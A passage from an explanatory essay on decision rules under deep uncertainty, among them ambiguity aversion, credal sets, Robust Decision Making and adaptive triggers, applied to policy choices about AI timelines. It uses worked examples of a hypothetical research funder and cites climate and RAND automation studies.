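where EVₘ(a) is the policy's expected value under distribution m and μₘ is her subjective probability that m is correct. If Φ is a straight line, she simply averages the expected values. If Φ curves downward, she dislikes spread between them, so a policy loses credit when distributions disagree about its value.

The next table gives equal weight to the distributions with credences of 0.4 and 0.9, and uses Φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), where a smaller θ means stronger aversion. The scores are in the same units as the payoffs.

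| θ | Score for A | Score for B | Effective weight on the 0.4 distribution when judging A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aversion | 0.1829 | 0.1759 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.1784 | 0.1759 | 70% |
| 0.02 | 0.1731 | 0.1758 | 90% |

A loses its lead when θ falls to about 0.03. As θ approaches zero, the rule becomes the worst-case rule. B's score barely changes because its expected value is almost the same under both distributions. Heal and Millner point out that the effective weights depend on the policy, so stronger aversion doesn't always change a policy in the same direction. More caution about climate models might mean faster emissions cuts or slower ones, depending on which model predicts the worst outcome for a given level of cuts.

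The rule also brings back part of the original dispute, because someone must choose the weights μₘ. If the funder gives 80 percent of the weight to the 0.4 distribution, her average credence is 0.5, and B leads even without any aversion. However, the formula does keep disagreement about the weights separate from disagreement about caution.

### Penalties for distance from a reference distribution

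An approach associated with the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent begins with one reference distribution that the decision maker finds reasonable but doesn't fully trust. She imagines an opponent who can replace it with a worse one but incurs a penalty that rises with the distance between the two distributions. A common measure of distance is relative entropy, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/πᵢ), where πᵢ is the reference probability of scenario i and pᵢ is the probability the opponent assigns to it.

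*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* derives the result. If policy a pays Uᵢ in scenario i and the penalty is ξ times the relative entropy, the worst the opponent can do is reduce the policy's score to

−ξ ln Σ πᵢ e^(−Uᵢ/ξ).

The opponent reaches it by multiplying each reference probability by e^(−Uᵢ/ξ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability towards scenarios in which the policy does badly. When ξ is very large, the penalty keeps the probabilities almost unchanged, so the score is close to the ordinary expected value. The formula has the same form as smooth ambiguity aversion with an exponential Φ, but here the opponent reweights scenarios instead of forecasters' distributions.

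Suppose the funder's reference credence in short timelines is 0.65. With ξ = 0.2, A scores 0.1785 and B scores 0.1759. With ξ = 0.1, A falls to 0.1740 while B stays at 0.1759, so the ranking reverses. At ξ = 0.1, the opponent lowers the credence to 0.44 when judging A but only to 0.64 when judging B, because B has almost the same value in both scenarios.

This means the analyst doesn't have to set hard limits on the credence, but ξ is no easier to agree on. If ξ approaches zero, the opponent can shift all the probability to medium timelines, which puts the credence well outside the range of 0.4 to 0.9. Each schedule's score then becomes its payoff in its worst scenario, 0.127 for A and 0.172 for B. The decision maker can prevent this by admitting only distributions within a fixed distance of the reference. Under the worst-case rule, they would then choose A if the limit is below about 0.016,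 the distance from 0.65 to the break-even credence of 0.5625, and B if it is above. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* acknowledges that the axioms don't determine the best distance measure or the best limit.

### The case for a single distribution

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational person should choose as if she had one probability distribution. Their main support is Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms must act as if maximising expected utility under a single distribution, even if she has never written one down. The central axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them.

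The worst-case rule violates this principle. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on blue could have no chance, so the rule selects red. If both bets also win on yellow, the bet on red or yellow could have a chance as low as 1/3, while the bet on blue or yellow has a chance of exactly 2/3, so the rule selects blue or yellow. Adding the same prize for yellow to both bets has reversed the choice. Many people choose this way in experiments, although the Stanford Encyclopedia cites some experiments that found this pattern to be rarer than researchers had thought.

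A worst-case rule can lead a committee to reject a guaranteed gain when it makes a series of choices separately. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrates the problem with two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. In a policy version, one programme loses 10 if AI arrives early and gains 15 if it arrives late, while another gains 15 if AI arrives early and loses 10 if it arrives late. Together they gain 5 whatever happens. A committee that applies the worst-case rule to each programme separately rejects both, because each could lose 10. No single probability of early arrival would justify rejecting both, since the first programme has a positive expected value when that probability is below 0.6 and the second does when it is above 0.4.

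Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise. Chandler and others replied that some rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has accepted the point. A worst-case chooser who looks ahead takes the first programme because she knows she will want the second once she has it. The unanimity rule still permits refusing both, which some philosophers regard as acceptable. In practice, a government can address the problem by comparing packages of policies instead of approving each policy separately, though it can't always know what proposals will come next.

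Set-based rules can also make people refuse free information. Suppose someone writes a statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and then hides which side is heads. A bettor who judges bets by their worst expected value is offered a bet that gains 3 if the coin lands heads and loses 2 if it lands tails. Before she sees how the coin lands, the bet has an expected gain of 0.5, so she accepts it. Her credence in the statement ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If she sees the statement facing up, the coin has landed heads exactly when the statement is true, so her credence in heads also ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Her worst expected value is then −1, and she refuses the bet. The same happens if she sees the denial, so before the toss she would pay up to 0.5 not to look.

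Philosophers call this widening dilation. It can't give a precise Bayesian a reason to refuse free information, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that receiving such information before choosing never lowers expected value under a single distribution. The bettor could avoid the loss by committing to the bet in advance, but after looking she would be following a plan that she would reject under her rule. Heal and Millner concede that no rule of this kind lets people keep to their plans in every possible sequence of choices, though it can in any particular one.

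*Model Uncertainty and Policy Choice* (Isaac, 2013), a paper in the philosophy of climate science, gives a more practical defence of precise numbers. Isaac accepts that there is no agreed way to judge rival climate models, because modellers must trade off virtues such as matching past data and representing mechanisms realistically. He still wants explicit subjective probabilities because they help show what a policy dispute is about. People who disagree about a policy may differ over how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be or how much risk is acceptable. More data might settle a dispute about likelihood but not one about values, and a general appeal to precaution hides which kind of dispute it is. He also thinks that if modellers don't assign probabilities, politicians will do so implicitly.

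Isaac's example is monetary policy. Economists had argued over whether governments should try to steer national income when they are unsure how strongly it responds. Later work represented both positions in one model, in which the policymaker gives a weight w to missing the target and 1 − w to making income less stable. Suppose income is 10 below target, and each unit of intervention raises it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 that is unrelated to other influences on income. The best intervention is 8 units when w is 0.5, 5 units when w is 0.2, and none when w is 0. Activists and sceptics who accept these figures about the economy can therefore see that they disagree about w.

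### The case for keeping a set

Defenders of credal sets argue that a precise number misstates the evidence. A probability of 0.5 could describe a coin tossed ten thousand times or a question nobody knows anything about, and expected-value calculations treat these cases alike. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that assigning a precise number cannot make up for a lack of information.

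Heal and Millner accept that each of Savage's axioms looks compelling on its own, but they think people should judge axioms by their combined implications. One implication is that a decision maker must act as if she knew frequencies she doesn't know. They compare the axioms to Euclid's, whose geometry mathematicians once thought was the only one possible. They recommend expected utility wherever objective probabilities are available.

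They also consider Howard Raiffa's argument that someone who distrusts an urn with unknown proportions of two colours can toss a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on, which guarantees an even chance of winning. They find this persuasive for urns, because the symmetry between the colours suggests a natural distribution over the possible contents. The chance of a war in the South China Sea in 2050 has no such symmetry. AI timelines are more like the war than the urn, since there is no obvious pair of equally matched possibilities to toss a coin between.

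Another reason for caution in public decisions is that few people prefer unknown odds to known ones in choices that affect only themselves, while many are indifferent and many prefer known odds. A policymaker who doesn't know each citizen's attitude can reasonably compromise on mild aversion to unknown odds. This justifies an α a little above 0.5 in the Hurwicz rule, which isn't enough to move the funder from A to B, let alone to justify looking only at the worst case.

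Isaac's argument for explicit numbers is sound, but it doesn't require a single distribution. An analyst who reports the expected-value gap under each forecaster's distribution shows where they disagree just as clearly. The real disagreement is about how to make the final choice, and defenders of sets don't agree on a rule for that either. Seamus Bradley, whose thesis on scientific uncertainty defends sets of probabilities, describes his conclusions about climate decisions as largely negative, because choosing under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

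### How wide to make the set

A set that is too wide is little help in ranking policies. If the funder admits every credence from 0 to 1, unanimity can't rank A and B, and the worst-case and regret rules both choose B. Ordinary evidence won't narrow her range. If a report is four times as likely when timelines are short as when they are medium, updating on it still leaves a credence of 0 at 0 and a credence of 1 at 1, so her range stays 0 to 1 however many such reports she reads.

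A somewhat narrower set can learn from the same report.

| Range before the report | Range after one report | Ranking of A and B by unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | None |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.04 to 0.997 | None |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.73 to 0.97 | A first |

With a range of 0.01 to 0.99, A would rank first under every distribution in the set only after four independent reports of this strength. The width of the set therefore determines how much evidence a government will demand before it acts.

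One proposed remedy is to drop distributions that gave a very low probability to what happened. The result depends on the cut-off. A 5 percent cut-off would remove all of the AI Futures Project's earlier model-based distributions, including the most aggressive one, which came closest to being right. Each gave less than 4 percent to the acceleration the group now infers from METR's report.

A set that is too narrow brings back the original dispute. If the analyst admits only credences from 0.6 to 0.7, A ranks first by unanimity, but a forecaster at 0.5 will object to being left out. Using the full spread of a panel's answers avoids this objection but gives the most extreme member great influence over the worst-case rule. Trimming the extremes reduces that influence, though the extreme forecaster may have noticed something the others missed. Even the full spread may leave out the right credence,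 because the members may share a mistaken assumption and all be wrong in the same direction.

People who can't agree on the whole set may still agree on what matters for a particular choice. To rank A and B by unanimity, they need only decide whether credences on both sides of 0.5625 are reasonable. It makes no difference whether the upper limit is 0.9 or 0.95. If a choice depends on whether the credence is above or below 0.02, the same people would have to argue about the low end of the range, where they probably have the least evidence.

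## Searching many scenarios for policies that hold up

People who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree on a policy if they can find out which parts of the forecast affect the choice. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, uses a computer to find those parts. The analyst runs each policy through many combinations of inputs, without assigning them probabilities, and identifies the conditions under which it does badly. She then asks how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. This standard is looser than the one for a robust ranking, which must hold under every admitted distribution.

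### The steps of the method

The funder's choice between the quick and slow programmes is small enough to work through by hand. The analyst first lists the policies, the uncertain inputs and a plausible range for each input. The slow programme previously took eight years, but suppose it could now take from 4 to 12 years, and AI could arrive in any year from 1 to 20. Counting in whole years, that gives 9 × 20 = 180 scenarios. The quick programme yields 10 in every scenario. The slow one yields 18 if it is ready by the year AI arrives and nothing otherwise.

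Next she runs both policies in every scenario and calculates their regret. The slow programme is late in 63 scenarios, or 35 percent, and has a regret of 10 there. In the other 117, the quick programme has a regret of 8.

She then looks for a simple description of the failures, which is called scenario discovery. She can do this with a chart if there are two inputs, but needs an algorithm if there are twenty. A common choice, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with the full range of every input and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one of them, picking the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining scenarios. Analysts judge the description by its coverage (the share of all failures it includes) and its density (the share of its scenarios that are failures). The description "AI arrives before year 8" includes 63 scenarios, of which 53 are failures of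 the slow programme, so its coverage and density are both 84 percent. Adding "and the programme takes at least eight years" raises the density to 100 percent but lowers the coverage to 56 percent.

Knowing how a policy fails helps the analyst redesign it. The slow programme produces nothing until it is finished, so the funder could order a staged version that delivers rough methods first.

| Programme | Value if AI arrives before the slow programme would finish | Value if AI arrives later | Largest regret | Ranks first if the chance of early arrival is |
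|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | 8 | Above 56% |
| Slow | 0 | 18 | 10 | Below 33% |
| Staged | 6 | 15 | 4 | 33% to 56% |

The last column is the first to use probabilities. If P is the chance that AI arrives before the slow programme would finish, the expected values are 10, 18 − 18P and 15 − 9P. Two funders who put P at 35 and 50 percent would have disagreed about the original pair, which break even at 44 percent, but both prefer the staged programme. A funder at 20 percent still prefers the slow one. The three can now focus on whether P is above a third instead of arguing about the median or the far tail.

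### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a climate study that used the method on a larger scale. In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert asked when a government should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They modeled a varied population whose decisions about energy use affect the economy and government policy, which then affect people's later decisions.

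Robalino and Lempert knew some inputs well, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million), but could only place others within a range, such as the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs (0 to 0.1). There were far too many possible combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that would represent the rest. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, kept the others at their averages, and compared the regret of a tax, a subsidy, and both together.

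The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people had differing preferences and either the new technologies became much more productive as their use grew or people learned about them by adopting them. The study therefore identified facts about energy markets that someone could investigate, whereas an ordinary expected-value study could have reported that one policy was better by a certain amount.

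Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy did better as they varied the probability of high damage from climate change and the probability that the economy departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. An official who accepts the climate forecast but doubts that subsidies will speed up learning can find her position on such a map.

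Holding most inputs at their averages could hide a failure that occurs only at an extreme value of one of them. The analyst therefore finishes by searching the full range of inputs for counterexamples. If she finds any, she can revise the policies or the set of scenarios and repeat the analysis.

### What a robust strategy gives up

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) define robustness as accepting a small fall in a strategy's expected performance in return for a significant improvement in its worst cases. For a funder who puts P at 25 percent, the slow programme has an expected value of 13.5 and the staged one 12.75. Choosing the staged programme lowers her expected value by 0.75 and raises her worst result from 0 to 6.

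Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far her forecast is from the truth. Choosing the staged programme lowers her expected value by 2.55 if P is really 5 percent and raises it by 2.4 if P is 60 percent.

McInerney and colleagues added the possibility of abrupt climate change to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They compared expected-utility maximisation with two rules from finance that give more weight to the worst scenarios. The more robust strategies invested more in cutting emissions in the near term, and a decision maker using either rule would also pay more to reduce the uncertainty. Earlier, in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared expected utility with the precautionary principle and several robust approaches, using a model of a lake that suddenly deteriorates once pollution passes an unknown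 level. They found that a robust strategy could be preferable when there was deep uncertainty about potentially catastrophic effects.

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) measures how wrong a forecast must be before cautious planning gives better results. In its simulations, one decision maker treats the estimated probabilities as correct. Two others plan for the worst distribution within some distance of the estimate, one at a confidence level of 0.50 and the other at 0.95, which allows for larger errors. The simulations then make the true distribution steadily worse, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The decision maker who trusts the estimate does best when the error is small. The moderately cautious one overtakes at an error of about 0.2, and the very cautious one only at about 0.5.

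These results support a moderate allowance for error over a large one, unless the forecast is badly wrong. They also make the cautious rules look somewhat better than they should, because the simulated errors were always in the worst direction. An error in a forecast of AI timelines could instead make the optimal policy do better than expected.

### Eighty-one packages of automation incentives

In the RAND study *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied RDM to AI. He asked how a government that doesn't know how quickly AI will spread could maintain or speed up economic growth while limiting inequality. His economic model includes horizontal automation, which extends machines to tasks that people now do, and vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. The government can encourage or discourage each kind.

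Sytsma simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of scenarios that differed in the rate of automation, the improvement in productivity, and how far the economy's tasks complement one another. This complementarity determines how much output grows when only one task improves quickly. In an economy with two equally important tasks, making one ten times as productive raises output to 5.5 times its old level if the tasks are perfect substitutes. If they are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, output rises to only 1.8 times its old level, because the unimproved task limits total output.

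He judged the packages by yearly growth in income and inequality, by regret, and by robustness, which he defined as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the scenarios. He also looked for the input values at which a package began to fail.

For every objective he considered, all the best-performing packages strongly encouraged vertical automation. This may be because, as in the two-task example, complementarity changes the size of the gain from improving a machine's task, but the gain is positive either way.

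The best policy on horizontal automation, the spread of machines to new tasks, depended on the scenario. One approach strongly encourages both horizontal and vertical automation, and the other encourages vertical automation while moderating horizontal automation. The choice between them depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without government help. Experts dispute both, and these disputes are closely related to those over timelines and takeoff speed. A government could therefore begin with the vertical incentives and put off the decision on horizontal ones until it has better evidence.

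Several approaches could achieve moderate growth, but as the growth target rose, fewer policies succeeded, and those that did needed increasingly specific technological conditions. This was true even if the government accepted more inequality. A politician who promises transformative growth therefore relies much more on a forecast than one who promises to keep growth at its historical rate.

Sytsma suggests strong vertical incentives and moderate limits on horizontal expansion for a government that mainly wants to maintain historical growth while managing inequality. Officials might have trouble telling vertical changes from horizontal ones, since a company that installs a better AI system may be improving an automated process and replacing staff at the same time. He therefore calls for better ways to measure both in firms and industries. All 81 packages went through the same model, so an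 error in its equations could affect every scenario. The main outcomes were income and inequality, and a package that is robust for those could still be a poor choice for someone mainly worried about losing control of AI.

### Policies with triggers

The funder's staged programme follows the same plan whatever happens. An adaptive policy instead includes a plan to change course when certain evidence appears. Suppose the funder starts the slow programme but will switch to the quick one if she sees a warning sign that AI is coming early. The switch wastes some money, so she gets 8 instead of 10. If the sign appears in time in a share a of early-arrival cases, and falsely in a share f of the others, the expected value is

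8aP + (1 − P)(18 − 10f).

With P at 40 percent, the quick programme is worth 10, the slow one 10.8 and the staged one 11.4.

| Warning sign | In time, if AI arrives early | False alarm, if AI arrives late | Value of the adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 75% | 10% | 12.6 |
| Usually too late | 25% | 10% | 11.0 |
| Often false | 75% | 50% | 10.2 |

With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the adaptive policy matches the staged one only if the sign appears in time in at least 37.5 percent of early-arrival cases. The ability to change course therefore helps little without a reliable sign and enough time to respond.

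Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. For a government, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other policies suit only certain timelines. Aggressive near-term safety requirements, for example, suit a short timeline, while waiting to see how the workforce is affected suits a long one. Governments should state these timeline assumptions and plan to review them.

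A policy can be useful on every timeline without being the best use of the money on any of them. The RAND review raises this problem with the common argument that preparing too little for early AI would do more harm than preparing too much. Premature rules can favour large companies over new ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI, and discourage research that nobody will know was lost. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

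Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different kinds of policy on different evidence. Measures against dangerous capabilities should respond to demonstrations of those capabilities, even before a product is on sale, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They should also assume the shorter plausible timelines. Labour policies can wait for observed changes in wages, productivity and employment, but the government must build capacity for retraining and unemployment support years earlier. Support for research and skills should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

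Sarma and colleagues' examples of triggers are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume long timelines. The second is hard to observe from outside. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only guess how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI. Sarma and colleagues add that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

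RAND's team is cautious about "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. The team prefers triggers that start a reassessment, because the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, experts dispute its significance when a system crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

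This makes an adaptive policy less likely to lead to a foolish action, but people who disagreed about timelines may also disagree about whether the sign has really appeared. A compromise would be to make the review automatic but let officials choose the response, with a deadline for publishing their decision.

### Scenario tests in AI governance

A 2026 proposal would bring exploratory modelling, the computer simulation behind RDM, into the everyday work of AI governance organisations. Its author hopes someone else will build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt the model to test their own strategies and combine it with Dynamic Adaptive Planning, in which planners choose signposts in advance and prepare a response to each. A handful of written scenarios can't cover all the combinations of events that might follow a crisis. A naval blockade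 of Taiwan, for instance, could lead to many different situations depending on whether its chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and how the Dutch government treats exports of chipmaking machines.

The proposal presents this kind of modelling as missing from AI governance, although Sytsma had already applied it to automation. It also identifies serious difficulties. Companies and governments keep important developments secret, so a signpost may appear only when it is too late to prepare. Think tanks that share a basic model may all overlook the same danger, and AI companies could use a public version of that model to predict what the think tanks will do and outmanoeuvre them.

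The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy describe one future in much greater detail, by writing a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each stage, the writer asks what happens next and whether every country and company is already doing what best serves its interests. An agreement to slow AI development may look much weaker once the writer considers how each signatory would try to escape it.

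The group tested one of its own plans this way. In a draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could replace its best programmers. The group then realised that this agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and this changed its recommendations. A simulation would have revealed the problem only if its builder had thought to include verification.

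Laws that make AI companies liable for harm are another example. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a leading American company must decide whether to keep using an AI it doesn't fully trust while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The threat of lawsuits seems unlikely to settle that decision. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could help in a scenario about criminal misuse, or as part of a larger package. The exercise therefore replaces a general argument about liability with a more useful one about which danger is most likely.

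Passing the test isn't enough to justify a policy. The group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a building contractor, which rules out unrealistic bids but doesn't show which of the rest is best. It also warns that authors may become too attached to a scenario because they imagined it in detail. A story with ten turning points, each with a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, has only an 11 percent chance of happening as written. One reader objected to the test for self-interest because national leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim.

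Workshops can compare a few futures with less effort. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a workshop where participants considered two futures for employment. In one, called "Fast", jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Small groups revised a list of policies, looking for things to start now that would hold up in either future, and then voted on the most promising. The votes show which policies these participants supported, which is useful for building a coalition, but nobody simulated how the policies would perform.

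### The distribution hidden in a count of scenarios

Even with thousands of scenarios, ranking policies by the share in which they succeed can mislead, because that share depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. Suppose the funder counts a programme as successful if its regret is at most 5. The next table shows how often each programme succeeds when the analyst changes only the latest arrival year she includes.

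| Arrival years included | Scenarios | Quick | Slow | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90 | 69% | 31% | 100% |
| 1–20 | 180 | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| 1–40 | 360 | 17.5% | 82.5% | 100% |

The quick programme beats the slow one in the first row and loses in the others, even though no new information about AI separates the rows. Counting each scenario once has the same effect as giving them all equal probability, so every distant year the analyst adds makes late arrival seem more likely.

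The spacing of the scenarios matters too. If arrival times between 1 and 20 years are evenly spaced in years, 37 percent of them are below 8. If they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 2 years gets as many scenarios as 10 to 20, 69 percent are. The funder's break-even probability of 44 percent lies between the two. Spacing the scenarios can therefore amount to choosing a probability distribution, even when the analyst thinks she has avoided choosing one.

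Mogensen and Thorstad trace this problem back through the method's history. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed measuring an initial decision's robustness by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves open. They noted that this is equivalent to the Laplace criterion, which maximises expected utility with equal probabilities, if acceptable plans count as 1 and all others as 0. Lempert has cited Martin Starr's domain criterion as another precursor. It treats all possible probability assignments as equally important and selects the policy that is best under the largest number of them, so it still uses an even distribution, but over probability assignments instead of futures.

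Sytsma also measures robustness as a share of scenarios, so readers need to know his sampling ranges to interpret it. His finding about vertical incentives depends less on those ranges, because the incentives appear in all the best packages for every objective. Similarly, the staged programme succeeds in 100 percent of scenarios in every row of the table, so weighting the scenarios differently would not change that result.

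However, the staged programme's success depends on how much regret the funder tolerates. If she tolerates only 3.5, it succeeds in 65 percent of the 180 scenarios, the same as the slow programme, and if she tolerates only 2, it never succeeds. Analysts should therefore report results for several regret thresholds and sampling ranges. They can do this without rerunning the model, and they can also reweight the stored scenarios to match any forecaster's distribution and calculate the usual expected-value gap.

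### Probabilities and satisficing

Cooke thinks people use the term "deep uncertainty" as an excuse for not quantifying what they could. Many writers on climate change cite the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. Cooke points out that Knight was also willing to call these objective and subjective probability, and that economists at the time didn't know how to measure subjective probability. Knight anticipated testing a person's judgement on many different questions, which is the basis of Cooke's method.

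Cooke objects in particular to replacing distributions with ranges. A 1983 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts ranges for checking how sensitive a result is, but warns that carrying them through a whole analysis will generally produce an unrealistic spread. If six costs each lie between 0 and 10, their total could be anything from 0 to 60. But if the costs are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, the total has about a 95 percent chance of being between 16 and 44. A planner who prepares equally for 0 and 60 ignores what she knows about how unlikely those totals are.

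He also distinguishes deep uncertainty from "shallow" uncertainty, which comes from undefined terms and careless wording. Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is shallow, and forecasters can remove it by specifying what event they mean. Running thousands of scenarios without defining the event would only hide the problem.

Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions, despite the general demand for them, can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions in complex, deeply uncertain conditions. He recommends using several models, planning to learn, and having experts work out robust solutions with the people affected. His method also allows for probabilities, which Robalino and Lempert used to show when each climate policy was better. Their use of ranges to find the inputs that results are sensitive to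 is close to what the nuclear guide allows. Cooke's objection applies more strongly to an analyst who stops there and treats the range of results as a forecast.

The two approaches can be combined for AI timelines. Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions, and no good set of questions yet exists for the arrival of advanced AI. Scenario discovery can at least reduce how much the experts have to estimate. In the funder's case, they need to estimate only one probability, P, which they could do more carefully than estimating an entire joint distribution.

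Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the rule that usually accompanies RDM, under which decision makers choose a policy that is good enough across a wide range of futures or distributions. They see some appeal in it because a policy that is optimal under one person's best guess may be disastrous under other distributions that the evidence allows. It also avoids a problem with rules based only on the worst and best expected values, which give extreme distributions too much influence. If two tax policies perform almost identically in the extreme cases, such a rule could pick one for a tiny advantage at an extreme even though the other is much better in moderate conditions.

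They also point out that wanting a robust policy is not by itself a reason to settle for one that is "good enough". Starr's criterion counts how often a policy is the best, so it is robust without satisficing. The funder's programmes show how much this can matter. The table covers every value of P from 0 to 1 and counts each equally.

| Programme | Share of values at which it is best | Share at which it is within 3 of the best |
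|---|---|---|
| Quick | 44% | 72% |
| Slow | 33% | 61% |
| Staged | 22% | 89% |

Starr's criterion ranks the quick programme first and the staged one last. The staged programme comes first if we instead count every value at which a programme is nearly the best. Mogensen and Thorstad liken satisficing to approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they find acceptable, so a compromise candidate that few voters rank first can win.

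Mogensen and Thorstad think the complaint about hidden probabilities may be answerable, and the comparison also suggests an answer. A committee can give each member one vote without claiming that all members are equally likely to be right. But someone must still choose the members, and an analyst who adds many similar distributions gives more votes to the view they represent.

Mogensen and Thorstad advise against defining a satisfactory result by regret. Under that definition, as under the formal regret rule, adding an option can change the verdict on a programme whose own results stay the same.

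It is also unclear how anyone could show that robust satisficing leads to better decisions. Lempert and colleagues write that the benefits of RDM need empirical testing, but the policies take effect over decades, and existing studies are mostly about how people use and perceive the tools. Defenders can point to the failures of conventional methods under deep uncertainty, or argue that RDM fits what psychologists know about human judgement. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that those failures don't favour RDM over other alternatives, and that very little evidence shows which kinds of decision procedure work well over the long run.

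## What forecasters need to supply

Expected value, regret and satisficing all depend on forecasts, and AI forecasters usually provide a median date, which is not enough to rank two policies. The funder's slow programme ranks above the quick one if AI has less than a 44 percent chance of arriving before year 8. Two forecasters who share a median of year 9 could put that chance at 20 and 49 percent, so the slow programme would lead by 4.4 under the first forecast and trail by 0.8 under the second.

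Sarma and colleagues suggest that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters much less to decision makers than the general shift towards earlier forecasts. That is reasonable for policies that take a few months or several decades to work. But for a law that needs two or three years to take effect, the difference could decide whether it is worth passing.

### The forecasts a ranking requires

The forecast event must be the one that changes the policies' payoffs, and it must be defined clearly enough for an outsider to decide whether it has happened. Forecasters should give probabilities for dates on each side of the date at which a different policy becomes better, because standard percentiles may fall far from it. If the payoffs depend on two inputs together, forecasters also need to give conditional probabilities. They should give probabilities for the tails, including the chance that the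 event never happens. The analyst should collect each person's forecast before pooling them, because individual forecasts can't be recovered from an average.

Each forecaster should also say what evidence would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement to whether larger versions of current systems will reach AGI, how quickly capable AI would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. On the first question, they would look at how models that cost $10 billion or more to train perform on tasks unlike any in their training. On the speed of improvement, they would track how much AI research is done by AI. A rising share might only mean that companies need more automation to maintain their present pace, so forecasters should also name a measure of research output. Evidence about economic spread is harder to interpret because both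 sides can explain a slow start.

It is safer to base forecasts on measurements than on impressions. In a 2025 trial by METR, which the RAND review cites, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

### A request for one pair of policies

A request to forecasters about the funder's two programmes could begin by defining when AI has "arrived". For example, it could be when an independent evaluator reports that a single system has completed, without help, at least 80 of 100 undisclosed research projects that each took a skilled person a month. The table gives the remaining questions, with invented answers for one hypothetical forecaster.

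| Question | Specimen answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of arrival within 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 30 years? | 8, 19, 30, 41, 51 and 82% | Early tail and the dates that affect the ranking |
| What is the chance of arrival after 30 years, and of no arrival at all? | 12% and 6% | Late tail |
| How likely is the slow programme to take 6, 8 or 10 years? | 20, 50 and 30% | Second input |
| In each of those cases, what is the chance that AI arrives first? | 25, 42 and 68% | Joint distribution |
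| If a lottery chose the programme, would the choice change AI's arrival date? | By less than a month | Effect of the policy |
| What might you learn within a year that would change your answers most? | A finding that AI has doubled the pace of AI research (25% likely) | Value of waiting |
| Which models, data and colleagues did you rely on? | One published model and two colleagues | Overlap between forecasters |

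The fourth row changes which programme ranks first. If the analyst treated the two inputs as independent, the chance that AI arrives before the slow programme is ready would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 41 + 0.3 × 51 = 41.8 percent, and the slow programme would lead by about 0.5. The forecaster's conditional answers raise that chance to 46.4 percent, so the quick programme leads by about 0.4. The forecaster might think, for instance, that rapid AI progress would draw away the researchers the slow programme needs.

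The request doesn't mention the 44 percent threshold, because a forecaster who knew it and wanted a particular programme to win could adjust an answer just enough to change the result. The analyst should collect the answers privately, let the forecasters discuss them, collect revised answers, and publish both sets.

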